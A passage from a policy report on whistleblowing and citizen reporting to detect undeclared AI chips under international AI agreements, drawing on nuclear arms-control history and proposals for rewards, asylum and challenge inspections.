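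#### Rivals and hostile governments

A dealer who loses a large order might report the winner to delay delivery. Such a tip can still be true, and rivals often know the market better than officials do. The office should therefore check these tips like any others, but do so quietly and avoid stopping a shipment on one person's word. Otherwise, even a false tip could cause the delay the rival wanted.

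Governments may lie on a larger scale. Kerr writes in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* that the Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme as medical research and staged tours for international inspectors. She recommends vetting important intelligence sources for signs of manipulation. A government hiding chips could also send a chip office several dramatic false tips, let the inspections find nothing, and then cite those failures to discredit a true tip.

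#### Machine-written floods

Two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and about 12,000 in fiscal year 2025. With a language model, one person could quickly produce as many, each with different wording and a plausible address. Kerr warned that advances in machine-written text would make such campaigns easier to automate.

If an attacker added 9,000 false tips to the 1,000 in the example, 515 tips would pass the first check, and only 16 of them would be true. After a second independent check, 34 per cent of the remaining tips would be true, compared with 84 per cent without the added tips. A third check would raise the share to 89 per cent, but by then the office would have rejected about half of the 20 true tips.

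The office should therefore reduce the number of tips before the main checks begin. It can group tips that repeat one another, limit how many each email account can send, and automatically test whether addresses and serial numbers are real. It should not charge a fee, and it should not reject tips for poor writing, because a language model can produce a polished report and a driver who has a real address to report may write only one sentence.

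### Privacy and the fear of an informant culture

Critics may object that paying people to report hidden chips will encourage neighbours and colleagues to spy on one another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative shares some of this concern and wants societal verification not to rely on governments recruiting citizens as "whistleblowers or amateur spies". It also cites Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that gathered large amounts of personal information to search for signs of terrorism. Public outcry over the project in the early 2000s led Congress to close the office responsible.

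False accusations can also spread far beyond the authorities. After the Boston Marathon bombing, internet users wrongly identified several people as suspects. A chip office should therefore take reports privately and never ask the public to name or discuss suspects online.

The office can also collect much less than a general surveillance programme. It needs to know about large numbers of AI chips and where they are, so it has no reason to collect people's messages or political opinions. Even the strict draft agreement that would monitor clusters of 16 H100s would leave out almost every household, since that many chips cost about $480,000. The law should set a minimum number of chips and require the office to delete unfounded tips after a fixed period.

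The office should also reject tips based only on someone's nationality. Many chip rules are aimed at China, so Chinese-born employees could attract suspicion for doing their ordinary jobs.

Penalties for knowingly false tips would deter some malicious reports but would do little to deter people the office cannot identify. An innocent owner's main protection is therefore for the office to check tips carefully before inspectors arrive. The office should also pay for any damage or delay the inspectors cause.

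With these limits, the privacy objection seems weaker for chips than for most kinds of citizen reporting. The greater danger is that a later government will use the same portal to collect reports about what people do with AI. The law should therefore restrict the office to reports of undeclared or diverted chips, so that widening its scope would require a new vote.

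## Citizen reporting in arms control

Societal verification was first proposed for nuclear weapons. Physicists and lawyers who wanted disarmament expected inspectors to miss hidden bombs, so they proposed that citizens report on their own governments. Their plans addressed rewards, immunity and false tips decades before anyone wanted to count AI chips. The plans remain untested because no arms-control treaty has made reporting a citizen's right and duty. However, a few people have exposed secret weapons programmes without any such law to protect them.

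### "Inspection by the people"

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea of citizen reporting to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. In another early statement, Szilard doubted that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" could deal with the danger.

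Lewis Bohn developed the idea further in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, also developed it and called it "inspection by the people". He reasoned that a major evasion needs many participants, any of whom could ruin it with a single leak, as Bansak (2012) recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Others called it "non-physical inspection", because it searches for what people know instead of for materials or seismic signals. This approach suits stored AI chips, which give off no heat but are remembered by the people who delivered them.

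Melman's argument fits bombs better than chips in one respect. Under a complete ban, anyone who sees a bomb has seen a violation, but someone who sees AI chips usually can't tell whether the owner declared them.

The early proposals also called for new laws. According to Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993), Bohn wanted every treaty member to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from inspectors. Each government would have to publicise this law at home, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. The publicity rule is useful because foreign inspectors can check compliance by reading newspapers, even if they can't find hidden weapons. A chip authority could similarly check whether owners had told their staff how to report violations.

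Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, drafted similar clauses for a revised UN Charter. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would set rules for paying informants and giving them and their families asylum, and no country could penalise informants, directly or indirectly. Asylum matters because the violator may be the informant's own government, and a right to sue, like the one in the US chips bill, is worth little against a government that controls the courts.

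### Szilard's game of hidden bombs

Szilard (1961) returned to the subject in *On Disarmament*, an unpublished paper for a 1961 meeting of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He did not believe that foreign inspectors, however numerous, could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide. But any great power could leave a disarmament treaty if it suspected the others of cheating, so each government that wanted to keep the treaty would have to convince the others that it was hiding nothing.

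Szilard first imagined a speech by the American president. The president would admit that overzealous agencies might have hidden bombs, and would call it a patriotic duty to look for them and report them to an international commission. Anyone who exposed a major violation would receive $1 million tax-free (more than $10 million at today's prices) and could take the money and their family abroad. Because the president would already have blamed the agencies, the government could also accept a true report without admitting guilt.

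Szilard saw two weaknesses in this plan. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would get tired of looking. And Soviet citizens might not believe that an agency had acted against its government's orders, so they would not know how to take such a speech from their own leaders. Szilard had discussed citizen reporting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1960. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider the idea, but unsure whether it could create the conditions for people to report.

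His solution was a game in which the government would appoint small committees, each of which would hide a real bomb or rocket. A committee would earn a yearly bonus equal to its members' salaries for as long as its weapon stayed hidden. Each committee would describe its hiding place in a sealed, numbered envelope, and the government would deposit these with the commission, mixed with envelopes containing only blank paper. Citizens would then search for the weapons and earn a substantial reward for each one they reported. Whenever someone found a weapon, the government would have to identify the matching envelope. If it could not, it had hidden that weapon illegally.

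Other countries could also open some envelopes at random, and Szilard suggested a sample of fifty, to estimate what share of the hidden weapons citizens had found. Suppose citizens have found 60 weapons and 440 envelopes remain. If five of the fifty opened envelopes describe a hiding place, about 44 weapons are still hidden, and citizens have found roughly 58 per cent of the total. Repeated checks would show how long a weapon usually stays hidden.

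Szilard claimed that a government could hide illegal bombs no better than the committees hid theirs. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the government could reserve its most loyal people and best sites for the illegal bombs. But a citizen who finds a bomb cannot tell whether it belongs to the game, so reporting it is not an act of disloyalty. Szilard did not emphasise this advantage. The same game would be much safer with crates of AI chips than with bombs.

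He also proposed letting foreign governments hire American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, who would be immune from arrest. To make sure they were not spying on anything else, the commission would give the FBI the names of a few randomly chosen inspectors each year.

### Rotblat's scheme

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project before it built a bomb and later helped found Pugwash, revived the idea after the Cold War. He introduced the term "societal verification" in a 1992 article and set out the scheme in a 1993 book chapter.

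#### Why inspection could not be enough

Rotblat thought that the technology of the time was already good enough to verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals. The difficulty was getting from there to zero. For other weapons, he wrote, states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective. If a state hides 100 nuclear bombs and inspectors find 95, it keeps five. Those five hardly matter while its rivals have thousands, but they may be enough to blackmail rivals that have none.

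A few hidden chips don't give anyone as much power as a few hidden nuclear weapons, so a chip authority can tolerate more error than Rotblat could. The reasoning still applies to large stockpiles, because hidden chips become more valuable as others give up theirs.

#### A right and a duty

The treaty would require every member state to change its law so that citizens had both the right and the civic duty to tell an international authority about any attempted violation in their country. The law would require them to pass on such military secrets and would no longer treat doing so as treason.

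Rotblat acknowledged that citizen reporting goes against deep loyalties, such as those that keep children from telling on their siblings and workers from informing on their union. He hoped that education would build a wider "loyalty to mankind", and he expected states to give up some sovereignty, as the members of the European Community had. He also proposed testing the clause in the next treaties.

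He expected reports because hiding or building nuclear weapons takes many skilled people and complex facilities, the public fears nuclear war, and a few true reports are enough to start an investigation. He also cited a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies, in which clear majorities favoured making it a duty to report secret bomb-making. In every country, at least half of those interviewed said they would report it.

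The poll is weak evidence because the people who answered it had no secret to reveal and risked nothing by answering. In the 2010 survey of American federal employees, fewer than half of those who had seen wrongdoing told someone who could act on it.

#### Scientists as watchdogs

In the poll, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers were willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the people interviewed, but Rotblat thought the difference significant enough to treat them as the key group for citizen reporting. He also expected that any serious violation would require highly specialised scientists and engineers.

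He wanted scientists to form organisations that would watch for violations. These organisations would keep a register of people with the relevant skills and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for institutions that recruited more young scientists than their declared work needed, or that bought unusual amounts of certain equipment. Weapons laboratories would have to close or convert to civilian work, ending secret research, so a physicist who suddenly stopped publishing would stand out.

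Only part of the arms control approach to citizen reporting would work for AI chips. Leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so a researcher's silence reveals little. Unexplained purchases and recruitment are better signs. But an owner who only wants to store chips doesn't need researchers, so a watchdog group of warehouse managers and freight brokers would see more than a group of scientists.

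#### Rewards, hoaxes and dictatorships

Rotblat was less enthusiastic about rewards than Szilard was. He accepted that money might sometimes help, but thought people should report out of moral obligation and worried that payment would encourage false reports. Later evidence from qui tam suits is more favorable to rewards, at least for fraud.

He also feared that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. He proposed investigating each informant before acting, penalising deliberate lies and disregarding anonymous reports. Disregarding anonymous reports would do serious damage. It would have excluded the tip that started Singapore's chip investigation, and people in the most dangerous countries would take the greatest risk by giving their names.

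Rotblat argued that a dictatorship such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq would reveal its intentions and face sanctions if it refused to join the treaty. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report violations. This argument underrates the secret police, who could identify those citizens simply by watching the office entrances.

### Why states have not adopted it

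The first wave of proposals faded in the 1960s. Al-Sayed and colleagues blame American fears of spying and the rise of surveillance aircraft and satellites, which governments developed in secret and did not share. Bansak also cites reconnaissance satellites, along with the intensifying Cold War. Governments could use satellites to gather information about their rivals without having to let their own citizens report violations.

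Weak national laws are another obstacle. In WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, Bryan Lee notes that most states have not passed or enforced even basic laws to protect corporate whistleblowers. These states are unlikely to protect an engineer who reveals a missile.

The idea came closest to entering a treaty in 2017, when 130 states took part in talks on a nuclear weapons ban. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) called for a "Rotblat clause", which would have required member states to pass laws obliging citizens to report possible violations and protecting those who did. They also submitted a paper to the conference on 22 June, about two weeks before it adopted the treaty.

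The final text has no such clause. It requires governments to punish people who carry out forbidden activities but does not protect those who report them. Al-Sayed and colleagues, two of whom had proposed the clause, say that states did not agree to it but do not explain why. The proposal came late and from academics, and delegates may hardly have discussed it, so "rejected" may be too strong a word.

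The participating states also had little need for the clause. None of them had nuclear weapons, and 123 of the 130 already had comprehensive agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. The clause would have mattered most in the nine nuclear-armed states, none of which took part. Even so, it would have placed little burden on the participants, and their failure to adopt it suggests that more reluctant governments would be hard to persuade.

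### From informants to phones and satellites

The term came back after 2010 with a different emphasis. Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary for arms control, gave a lecture in Rotblat's memory in June 2012. In *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2012), she credited Rotblat with the concept but illustrated it with phones and social networks.

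One of her examples was a contest that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 2009. The agency moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams entered. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. It shared the prize with people who found a balloon and with those who had recruited the finders.

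The contest shows how quickly a reward can mobilise strangers. But DARPA wanted people to see the balloons, and nobody risked a job by reporting one. Paying recruiters might help a chip authority reach drivers and technicians it could never contact itself, but more people would then know who the informant was.

Gottemoeller also imagined thousands of tablets whose motion sensors would together detect the tremor of an illegal nuclear test. She suggested "public verification challenges", in which a government would recruit citizens with phones to help prove that it had no extra missiles in the woods. These challenges resemble Szilard's game without the hidden bombs, so they would lack his test of whether citizens could find something hidden. She acknowledged that governments might rig the challenges, and that some countries give their citizens too little freedom to take part. She wanted such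 methods to supplement existing inspections.

In 2014, a Nuclear Threat Initiative working group that included officials from the US departments of State, Defense and Energy defined societal verification as the use by states or international organisations of information that individuals and expert communities produce, without asking citizens to become whistleblowers. The group distinguished between observing, or gathering what people already publish, and mobilising, or asking them for something new.

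Lee, who belonged to the group, was sceptical of relying on the general public. He warned in WMD Junction that governments control the gateways to the internet, and that computer scientists had traced supposedly anonymous Twitter data back to its source. Social media are also full of mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. He preferred help from "select people", mainly experts, to "inspection by the people".

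This newer version has achieved a lot, and today's maps of data centres grew out of it. But it relies on public images and social media, which show what people can photograph or choose to post. It dropped the part of Bohn and Melman's original idea that is most useful for finding stored chips, which was to get information that only insiders have.

### Criticism of the newer version

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from researchers who sympathise with Rotblat. In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) argues that some of today's prominent efforts, co-opted by states, serve American and Western interests and do little to reduce nuclear danger.

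Al-Sayed and colleagues describe how citizen reporting can come to focus on rival countries without anyone intending it. Analysts begin with countries that their own government already distrusts. They buy satellite images, find something odd and tell the press, which leads to calls for an investigation. The investigation raises more questions, and the analysts buy more images. Most of these groups are in the United States and Western Europe, so the sites they examine are mostly elsewhere. Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account, but analysts who study only foreign rivals may instead increase distrust between countries.

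Citizen reporting on AI chips risks being biased, because American suspicion of China already directs much of the attention. But this bias is not inevitable, as Epoch AI showed by starting its map with data centres in the United States.

*The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, a debate among Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered whether people in developing countries would take part in such verification. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, from India, said that participants might face reprisals even if they broke no law. She also said that many people see arms control as a tool of Western domination and would not want to help, and that foreign inspections of any kind can recall colonial rule. She thought it might be irresponsible to encourage citizens of certain countries to join in.

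Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, doubted that Rotblat's legal duty would overcome this cynicism. He expected better results from people in supply chains, who have their own reasons to avoid being part of a violation. Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010, partly because of an investigation into a local engineering firm over parts for Libya's uranium programme. The law's heavy penalties could worry engineers who cared little about disarmament. Rajagopalan replied that small firms in India often ignored existing laws for short-term profit.

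Both points apply to chip dealers. A large cloud company in Malaysia has a reputation and future chip supplies to protect, while a small reseller may have neither. But the reseller's employees do not share its profits, and a reward or the threat of prosecution could still persuade one of them to report it, without any appeal to disarmament or loyalty to mankind.

Replying to Gottemoeller's speech, The Daily Signal raised a different objection, that the political response to cheating matters more than new ways of detecting it. As examples, it cited responses to violations by North Korea and Iran that it considered too weak. Detection still has value, since governments cannot respond to violations they do not know about. But the stalled inquiries at BIS suggest that the objection is partly right about chips too.

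### Three disclosures

No state adopted Rotblat's law, so the only historical evidence comes from people who revealed weapons programmes without such a law. The three best-known cases differ in who made the disclosure, what outsiders already knew and how much changed as a result.

#### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's arsenal

Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times in London, along with a detailed description of the work. The newspaper published his account on 5 October 1986.

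The CIA had concluded in 1974 that Israel had already made some nuclear weapons, and most published estimates before Vanunu's disclosures ran to a few dozen at most. Vanunu revealed details from inside the programme, including an underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. Experts consulted by the newspaper used the production rates he gave to calculate that Israel might have 100 to 200 weapons. Outsiders can miscalculate a total even from a technician's truthful description of the machines, and this estimate was probably too high, since independent analysts still put the arsenal at only about 90 some forty years later.

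The newspaper spent weeks checking the story. This was responsible, but the delay left Vanunu exposed. An Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome on 30 September, and others drugged him and shipped him to Israel before the article appeared. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country.

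According to Mian and colleagues, Vanunu said at his trial that he had wanted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons and open them to inspection. Israel has done neither. Because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he had not revealed a violation, and the IAEA had no right to demand access. His disclosure informed the public, but no authority could act on it.

#### Natanz and Arak

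At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. American officials later said that their intelligence agencies had already been watching the sites. But the public had not known about them, and the announcement gave the IAEA a reason it could cite publicly to question Iran. It did so in September, and its inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003.

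The group gave the correct location of Natanz but mistakenly described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research organization in Washington, used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant, which could also produce material for bombs.

Building Natanz in secret may not have been a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the inquiries that followed uncovered breaches, including uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring it. A tip about activity that may be legal can therefore still lead inspectors to violations.

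No insider has been publicly identified, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was one or what happened to them. The group credited its supporters inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information. If so, a government was using a citizens' group to publish its own findings, which is not societal verification. Being right did little to protect the group. The United States had listed its parent organisation, the Mujahedin-e Khalq, as a terrorist group in 1997, and closed the Council's Washington office in 2003.

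In the Bulletin debate, the Egyptian contributor, Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, drew on this case to argue that the IAEA should set up a safe, anonymous way for citizens and professionals to report (Ibrahim and colleagues). That seems right, because an insider who could report directly to inspectors would not have to trust an exile group with its own cause.

#### Hussein Kamel and Iraq

Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes, including the effort to hide them from the UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan after a power struggle within the family.

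By tracing imports, the inspectors had already found that Iraq had bought far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel fled, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

Fearing what Kamel would reveal, the Iraqi government blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a farm that held more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a nuclear weapon. Iraq did all this before the UN inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August, and its disclosures gave them more evidence than he did. An owner of hidden chips might react the same way if a senior manager left and nobody knew whom the manager was talking to.

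Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war, although it had kept designs and other records. In the months before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, but didn't mention his claim that they had been destroyed. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles. The inspectors had good reason to test what Kamel said, because he had a strong motive to exaggerate his importance and had lied to them for years. The officials who quoted him should have been just as cautious about the parts of his account that supported their case.

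Hussein Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Rotblat's scheme relies on conscience, but the informant who knew most about Iraq's weapons had helped to hide them and left because of a quarrel. A chip authority should expect some of its best informants to be former accomplices with personal motives. It should also record what they say about chips that no longer exist as carefully as what they say about hidden ones.

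## Reporting chips hidden by a government

When a company hides chips, its employees can report it to a government that has the power to fine the company, search its buildings and protect the employees. If the government itself has hidden the chips, perhaps in a military warehouse, the people who know about them have no one in their own country to report to.

Most of the tools that work against companies fail when a government hides the chips. The agency that would impose a fine is part of that government, so there is no fine to share with the informant. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue only in courts that may answer to the same leaders. Reporting may also be a crime. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about 5,000 chips at an army base has probably revealed military secrets, which many countries punish as espionage or treason. Givati's model implies that an authority should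 offer no reward when informants face very severe harm. An international scheme therefore has to make reporting much safer before it offers anyone money.

### What the proposals would do with a report

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements all include whistleblowers, but several leave important parts of the scheme blank.

| Proposal | Who receives the report | Who pays | Who protects the informant | What the report can trigger |
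|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Another government | That government, for verified information | Governments, through cross-border cooperation | Nothing automatic; inspections need the suspected state's consent |
| Scher and Thiergart | An unnamed operator of channels that withstand state surveillance | Nobody named | States that guarantee asylum | Nothing specified |
| Baker and colleagues | The other side's inspectors, in a building they control | Nobody named, though they suggest rewards for confirmed reports | Inspectors, by hiding who spoke; states, through asylum | Questions, then a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a demand to switch clusters off |
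| Harack and colleagues | A neutral facility, which gives both sides a pooled result | Nobody named | A non-aligned country that offers sanctuary | Nothing specified |
| The draft agreement | The agreement's technical body or any member state | Nobody | All member states | An inspection, if the whole Executive Council agrees |

Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods a government can use without the other side's consent. This makes a reward scheme easy to start but dangerous for informants, because someone who takes a rival government's money looks like a paid spy. They also warn that a determined state might block its employees' contact with the outside or keep its project small. To counter this, they propose regular in-person interviews, which do require the state's consent.

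*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed rules. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Member states may not prosecute or imprison them, cancel their visas or stop them from travelling. A state that mistreats an informant violates the agreement, and the Executive Council can respond with extra monitoring, a call for sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware.

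However, the confidentiality rules conflict, because the technical body must protect informants' identities but also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese or American engineer reported a site in their own country, their government would therefore see the report. The simplest fix is to give both governments the site's address and an approximate chip count but withhold the informant's name.

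The proposals disagree about how useful such reports would be. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on another country for clusters of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100s. They rate satellites as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower schemes can help in open settings, such as university research in free societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. A state can give secret work to loyal people and threaten the rest, and nobody can rule out that it has done either.

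The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Scher and colleagues stress how useful a report would be to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about a secret site, while Harack and colleagues ask how likely anyone is to make one.

Their pessimism seems justified for people inside a military base, but less so for those who handled the chips earlier. A government that buys foreign chips depends on sales staff, forwarders and customs brokers, some of whom live abroad, where its police and treason laws can't easily reach them. An international scheme should focus much of its effort on these people. A state that makes its own chips can keep more of the supply chain at home, leaving the scheme with fewer witnesses it could protect.

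### Private visits that hide who spoke

A state might prevent a whistleblower's message from getting out. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted connections and anonymity tools such as Tor do not protect someone whose computer contains spyware or whose desk is in view of a camera. They propose that inspectors control a small building near the workplace and that the state be required to send the relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer conversation would not give an informant away.

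The inspectors ask employees questions that both sides have agreed on. Employees can also compare parts of the state's declaration with what they know. They read it on a computer while a representative of each side supervises from where neither representative can see the screen. An employee who has never heard of a hidden stockpile might still notice that the declaration lists 2,000 chips at a site where technicians installed 3,000.

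Sending every employee would be impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000. The inspectors would have to focus on the most relevant people and check that the state had sent the right ones, for example by testing whether they knew what their jobs required. Sending impostors would also be risky for the state, because any of them could reveal the deception.

These visits protect informants less than the number of visitors suggests. Suppose 500 people visit every three months and 12 of them know about a hidden stockpile. If inspectors go to the site a week later, the security service has 12 suspects instead of 500. The inspectors can reduce this risk by waiting until they also have purchase records or satellite images that would justify the inspection, but the chips may be moved in the meantime.

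Harack and colleagues discuss a stronger form of anonymity, in which each visitor gives a single yes or no and both governments see only the combined result. That result would not give a location, and identifying one site among 10,000 would take 14 yes-or-no answers. If one visitor in a hundred pressed the wrong button, 500 visits would also produce about five false alarms, enough to obscure two true ones. A combined result could justify further questions but hardly an inspection of a military base.

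People may refuse private interviews even when inspectors have a clear right to hold them, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, said that by 7 March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had agreed to the inspectors' terms. The invasion began before any interviews took place abroad. Searchers later found no stockpiles, so refusing a private interview was poor evidence that someone was hiding weapons.

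An Iraqi scientist who accepted a private interview made a visible choice. Baker and colleagues propose mandatory interviews, so attending would reveal nothing about an employee. The draft agreement gives up part of this advantage by letting the home state oversee interviews with AI researchers to prevent misconduct, since almost no one would speak freely with an official in the room. The state could instead approve the questions beforehand and ask its employees afterwards whether the inspectors had kept to them.

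### Asylum and relocation

Even if a state could not find out who had reported its hidden chips, it could threaten everyone who knew about them, or their families. The draft agreement therefore requires members to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue safe-conduct travel documents and arrange secure transit.

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year and their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. These laws show that a government can admit informants, but they don't solve the harder problem of getting people out of a country whose government wants to keep them.

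Edward Snowden's case shows why travel documents matter. The United States revoked his passport in June 2013, after he had leaked details of secret surveillance programmes, and he spent more than five weeks in a Moscow airport before Russia granted him asylum. An informant on hidden chips could be stranded in the same way, although Snowden was not reporting a treaty violation. If all members agreed in advance to honour a safe-conduct document, a revoked passport would matter less once the informant was abroad, but the document would not help the informant leave the home country.

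Snowden's refuge in Russia also made it easier for critics to call him a traitor. Harack and colleagues suggest giving informants permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country, which would weaken that accusation. The home state might also worry less about a rival questioning the informant on other secrets.

The agreement should not rely on ordinary refugee law. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but a state could describe its case against a whistleblower as a normal prosecution for leaking secrets. Scher and colleagues suggest an amendment or supplementary agreement to make clear that AI whistleblowers can qualify. One practical model is the International Criminal Court, which has agreements with member states that take in endangered witnesses. A special fund helps countries that are willing to take witnesses in but lack the means.

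The technical body can also wait to act on a report until the informant's family is abroad, unless the chips are about to move. Before informants give their names, it should tell them whether it can evacuate them and which relatives it can include. Evacuating only a spouse and children leaves parents and siblings within the state's reach.

### A treaty fund for rewards

Scher and colleagues left rewards for whistleblowers out of their text, noting that people may see them as paying citizens to defect on their own countries. Governments already make such offers. For example, the US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers up to $5 million for information that disrupts the financing of North Korea's weapons programmes. A reward should look less like payment for spying if it comes from a fund that the informant's own state contributes to than if it comes from a rival government.

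Because there will be no fine to collect, members would have to pay into the fund in advance. A yearly fee of $5 per chip on the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted would raise about $101 million. Suppose an informant who exposed 10,000 chips received the fixed payment of $5 million discussed earlier, and relocating a family cost $150,000 a year for ten years. Each case would then cost $6.5 million, and the fund could pay for about 15 a year.

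The accused state must have no vote on the award. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone can confirm independently, which discourages made-up reports. But inspectors can't confirm a report if the state refuses to admit them. The fund should therefore pay part of the reward when sales records or images support the report and the state refuses access. It should pay in full if the state admits under questioning that it has the chips.

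Reward money is useful mainly to people who have left the country. An engineer who stays and suddenly becomes rich will attract attention, so the fund should be able to hold a reward abroad for years. No plausible payment makes up for a high chance of being caught if the person risks life in prison. But $5 million might well persuade a customs broker in another country, who faces much less danger.

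### From a credible report to an inspection

Under the draft agreement, a credible report can lead to a challenge inspection, an inspection of a suspected site at another state's request. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting state and the host must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

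The vote is the weak point because the Council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own warehouse. Even a state that did not use its veto would learn of the suspicion before the 24 hours began.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state votes. A chip agreement should copy this rule, which the United States and China have both already accepted for chemical weapons. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, despite several public accusations of cheating. A right to inspect may therefore achieve little if governments are too afraid of embarrassment or retaliation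 to use it.

Some reports will justify less than an inspection. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the other side could demand that the state switch off some or all of its known clusters while the investigation continues. That would not stop a hidden cluster, but the accused state would lose the use of those known clusters for as long as it delayed. The draft agreement also lets a member raise a concern directly with the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Five days is far too long if the suspected chips are in crates, because the state could move them before it has to answer.

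### Spying, planted tips and military secrets

States would object that foreign governments could use the reporting channel for espionage. This is a real danger, because every private visit would give a foreign inspector a few minutes alone with someone who knows secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that the two sides can agree in writing on what employees may disclose and what inspectors may ask. Employees could then report improper questions to their own government.

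The list of questions about hidden chips can be very short. If an agreement only limits how many chips a state may own, inspectors need to know how many chips there are and where, but not what they compute. This is much narrower than Rotblat's scheme, which would have exposed any military secret connected with a violation. But limiting the questions can't prevent an inspector from quietly recruiting someone. A state could reduce that risk by having inspectors from two rival countries attend together, though informants would then have to trust both.

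A rival might also plant a false accusation to get inspectors into a sensitive base. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that states can abuse challenge inspections unless the rules define them carefully. The danger is greater under the draft agreement, because it permits members to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort if they have "credible evidence" of certain violations, so a convincing lie could contribute to a military strike. The agreement should state that an informant's word counts as credible evidence for an attack only if independent evidence supports it.

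A state hiding chips could also use up the annual limit of 20 inspections by arranging false tips about its own empty warehouses. Inspections that find nothing within a day or two should therefore count for less against the limit, or the technical body should be able to request extra inspections when it suspects manipulation.

The most serious objection is that military secrets could be lost. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected him. A military that depends on AI chips may likewise fear that an enemy would use a list of the chips' locations to target them. An honest state could have good reasons to refuse, so a refusal does not prove that it is cheating.

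Harack and colleagues offer several partial answers:

- **Separate sites:** States can keep AI chips away from weapons and other sensitive equipment. An inspector who walks through an ordinary data centre sees little except the building, the machines and their connections.
- **Delayed disclosure:** A state can deposit an encrypted list of its sites at the start and reveal entries later, when someone challenges them. It cannot change the list in the meantime.
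- **Temporary exemptions:** An agreement can begin by excusing a few sites from some checks and tighten the limit over time.

The encrypted list works especially well for hidden chips. If an informant names a warehouse, the state can reveal that one entry to show that it had already declared the chips. If it has no such entry, the other members have good grounds for an inspection. Exemptions are riskier, because an exempt base is an obvious place to keep undeclared chips. Each exemption should at least limit the site's number of chips and its power supply.

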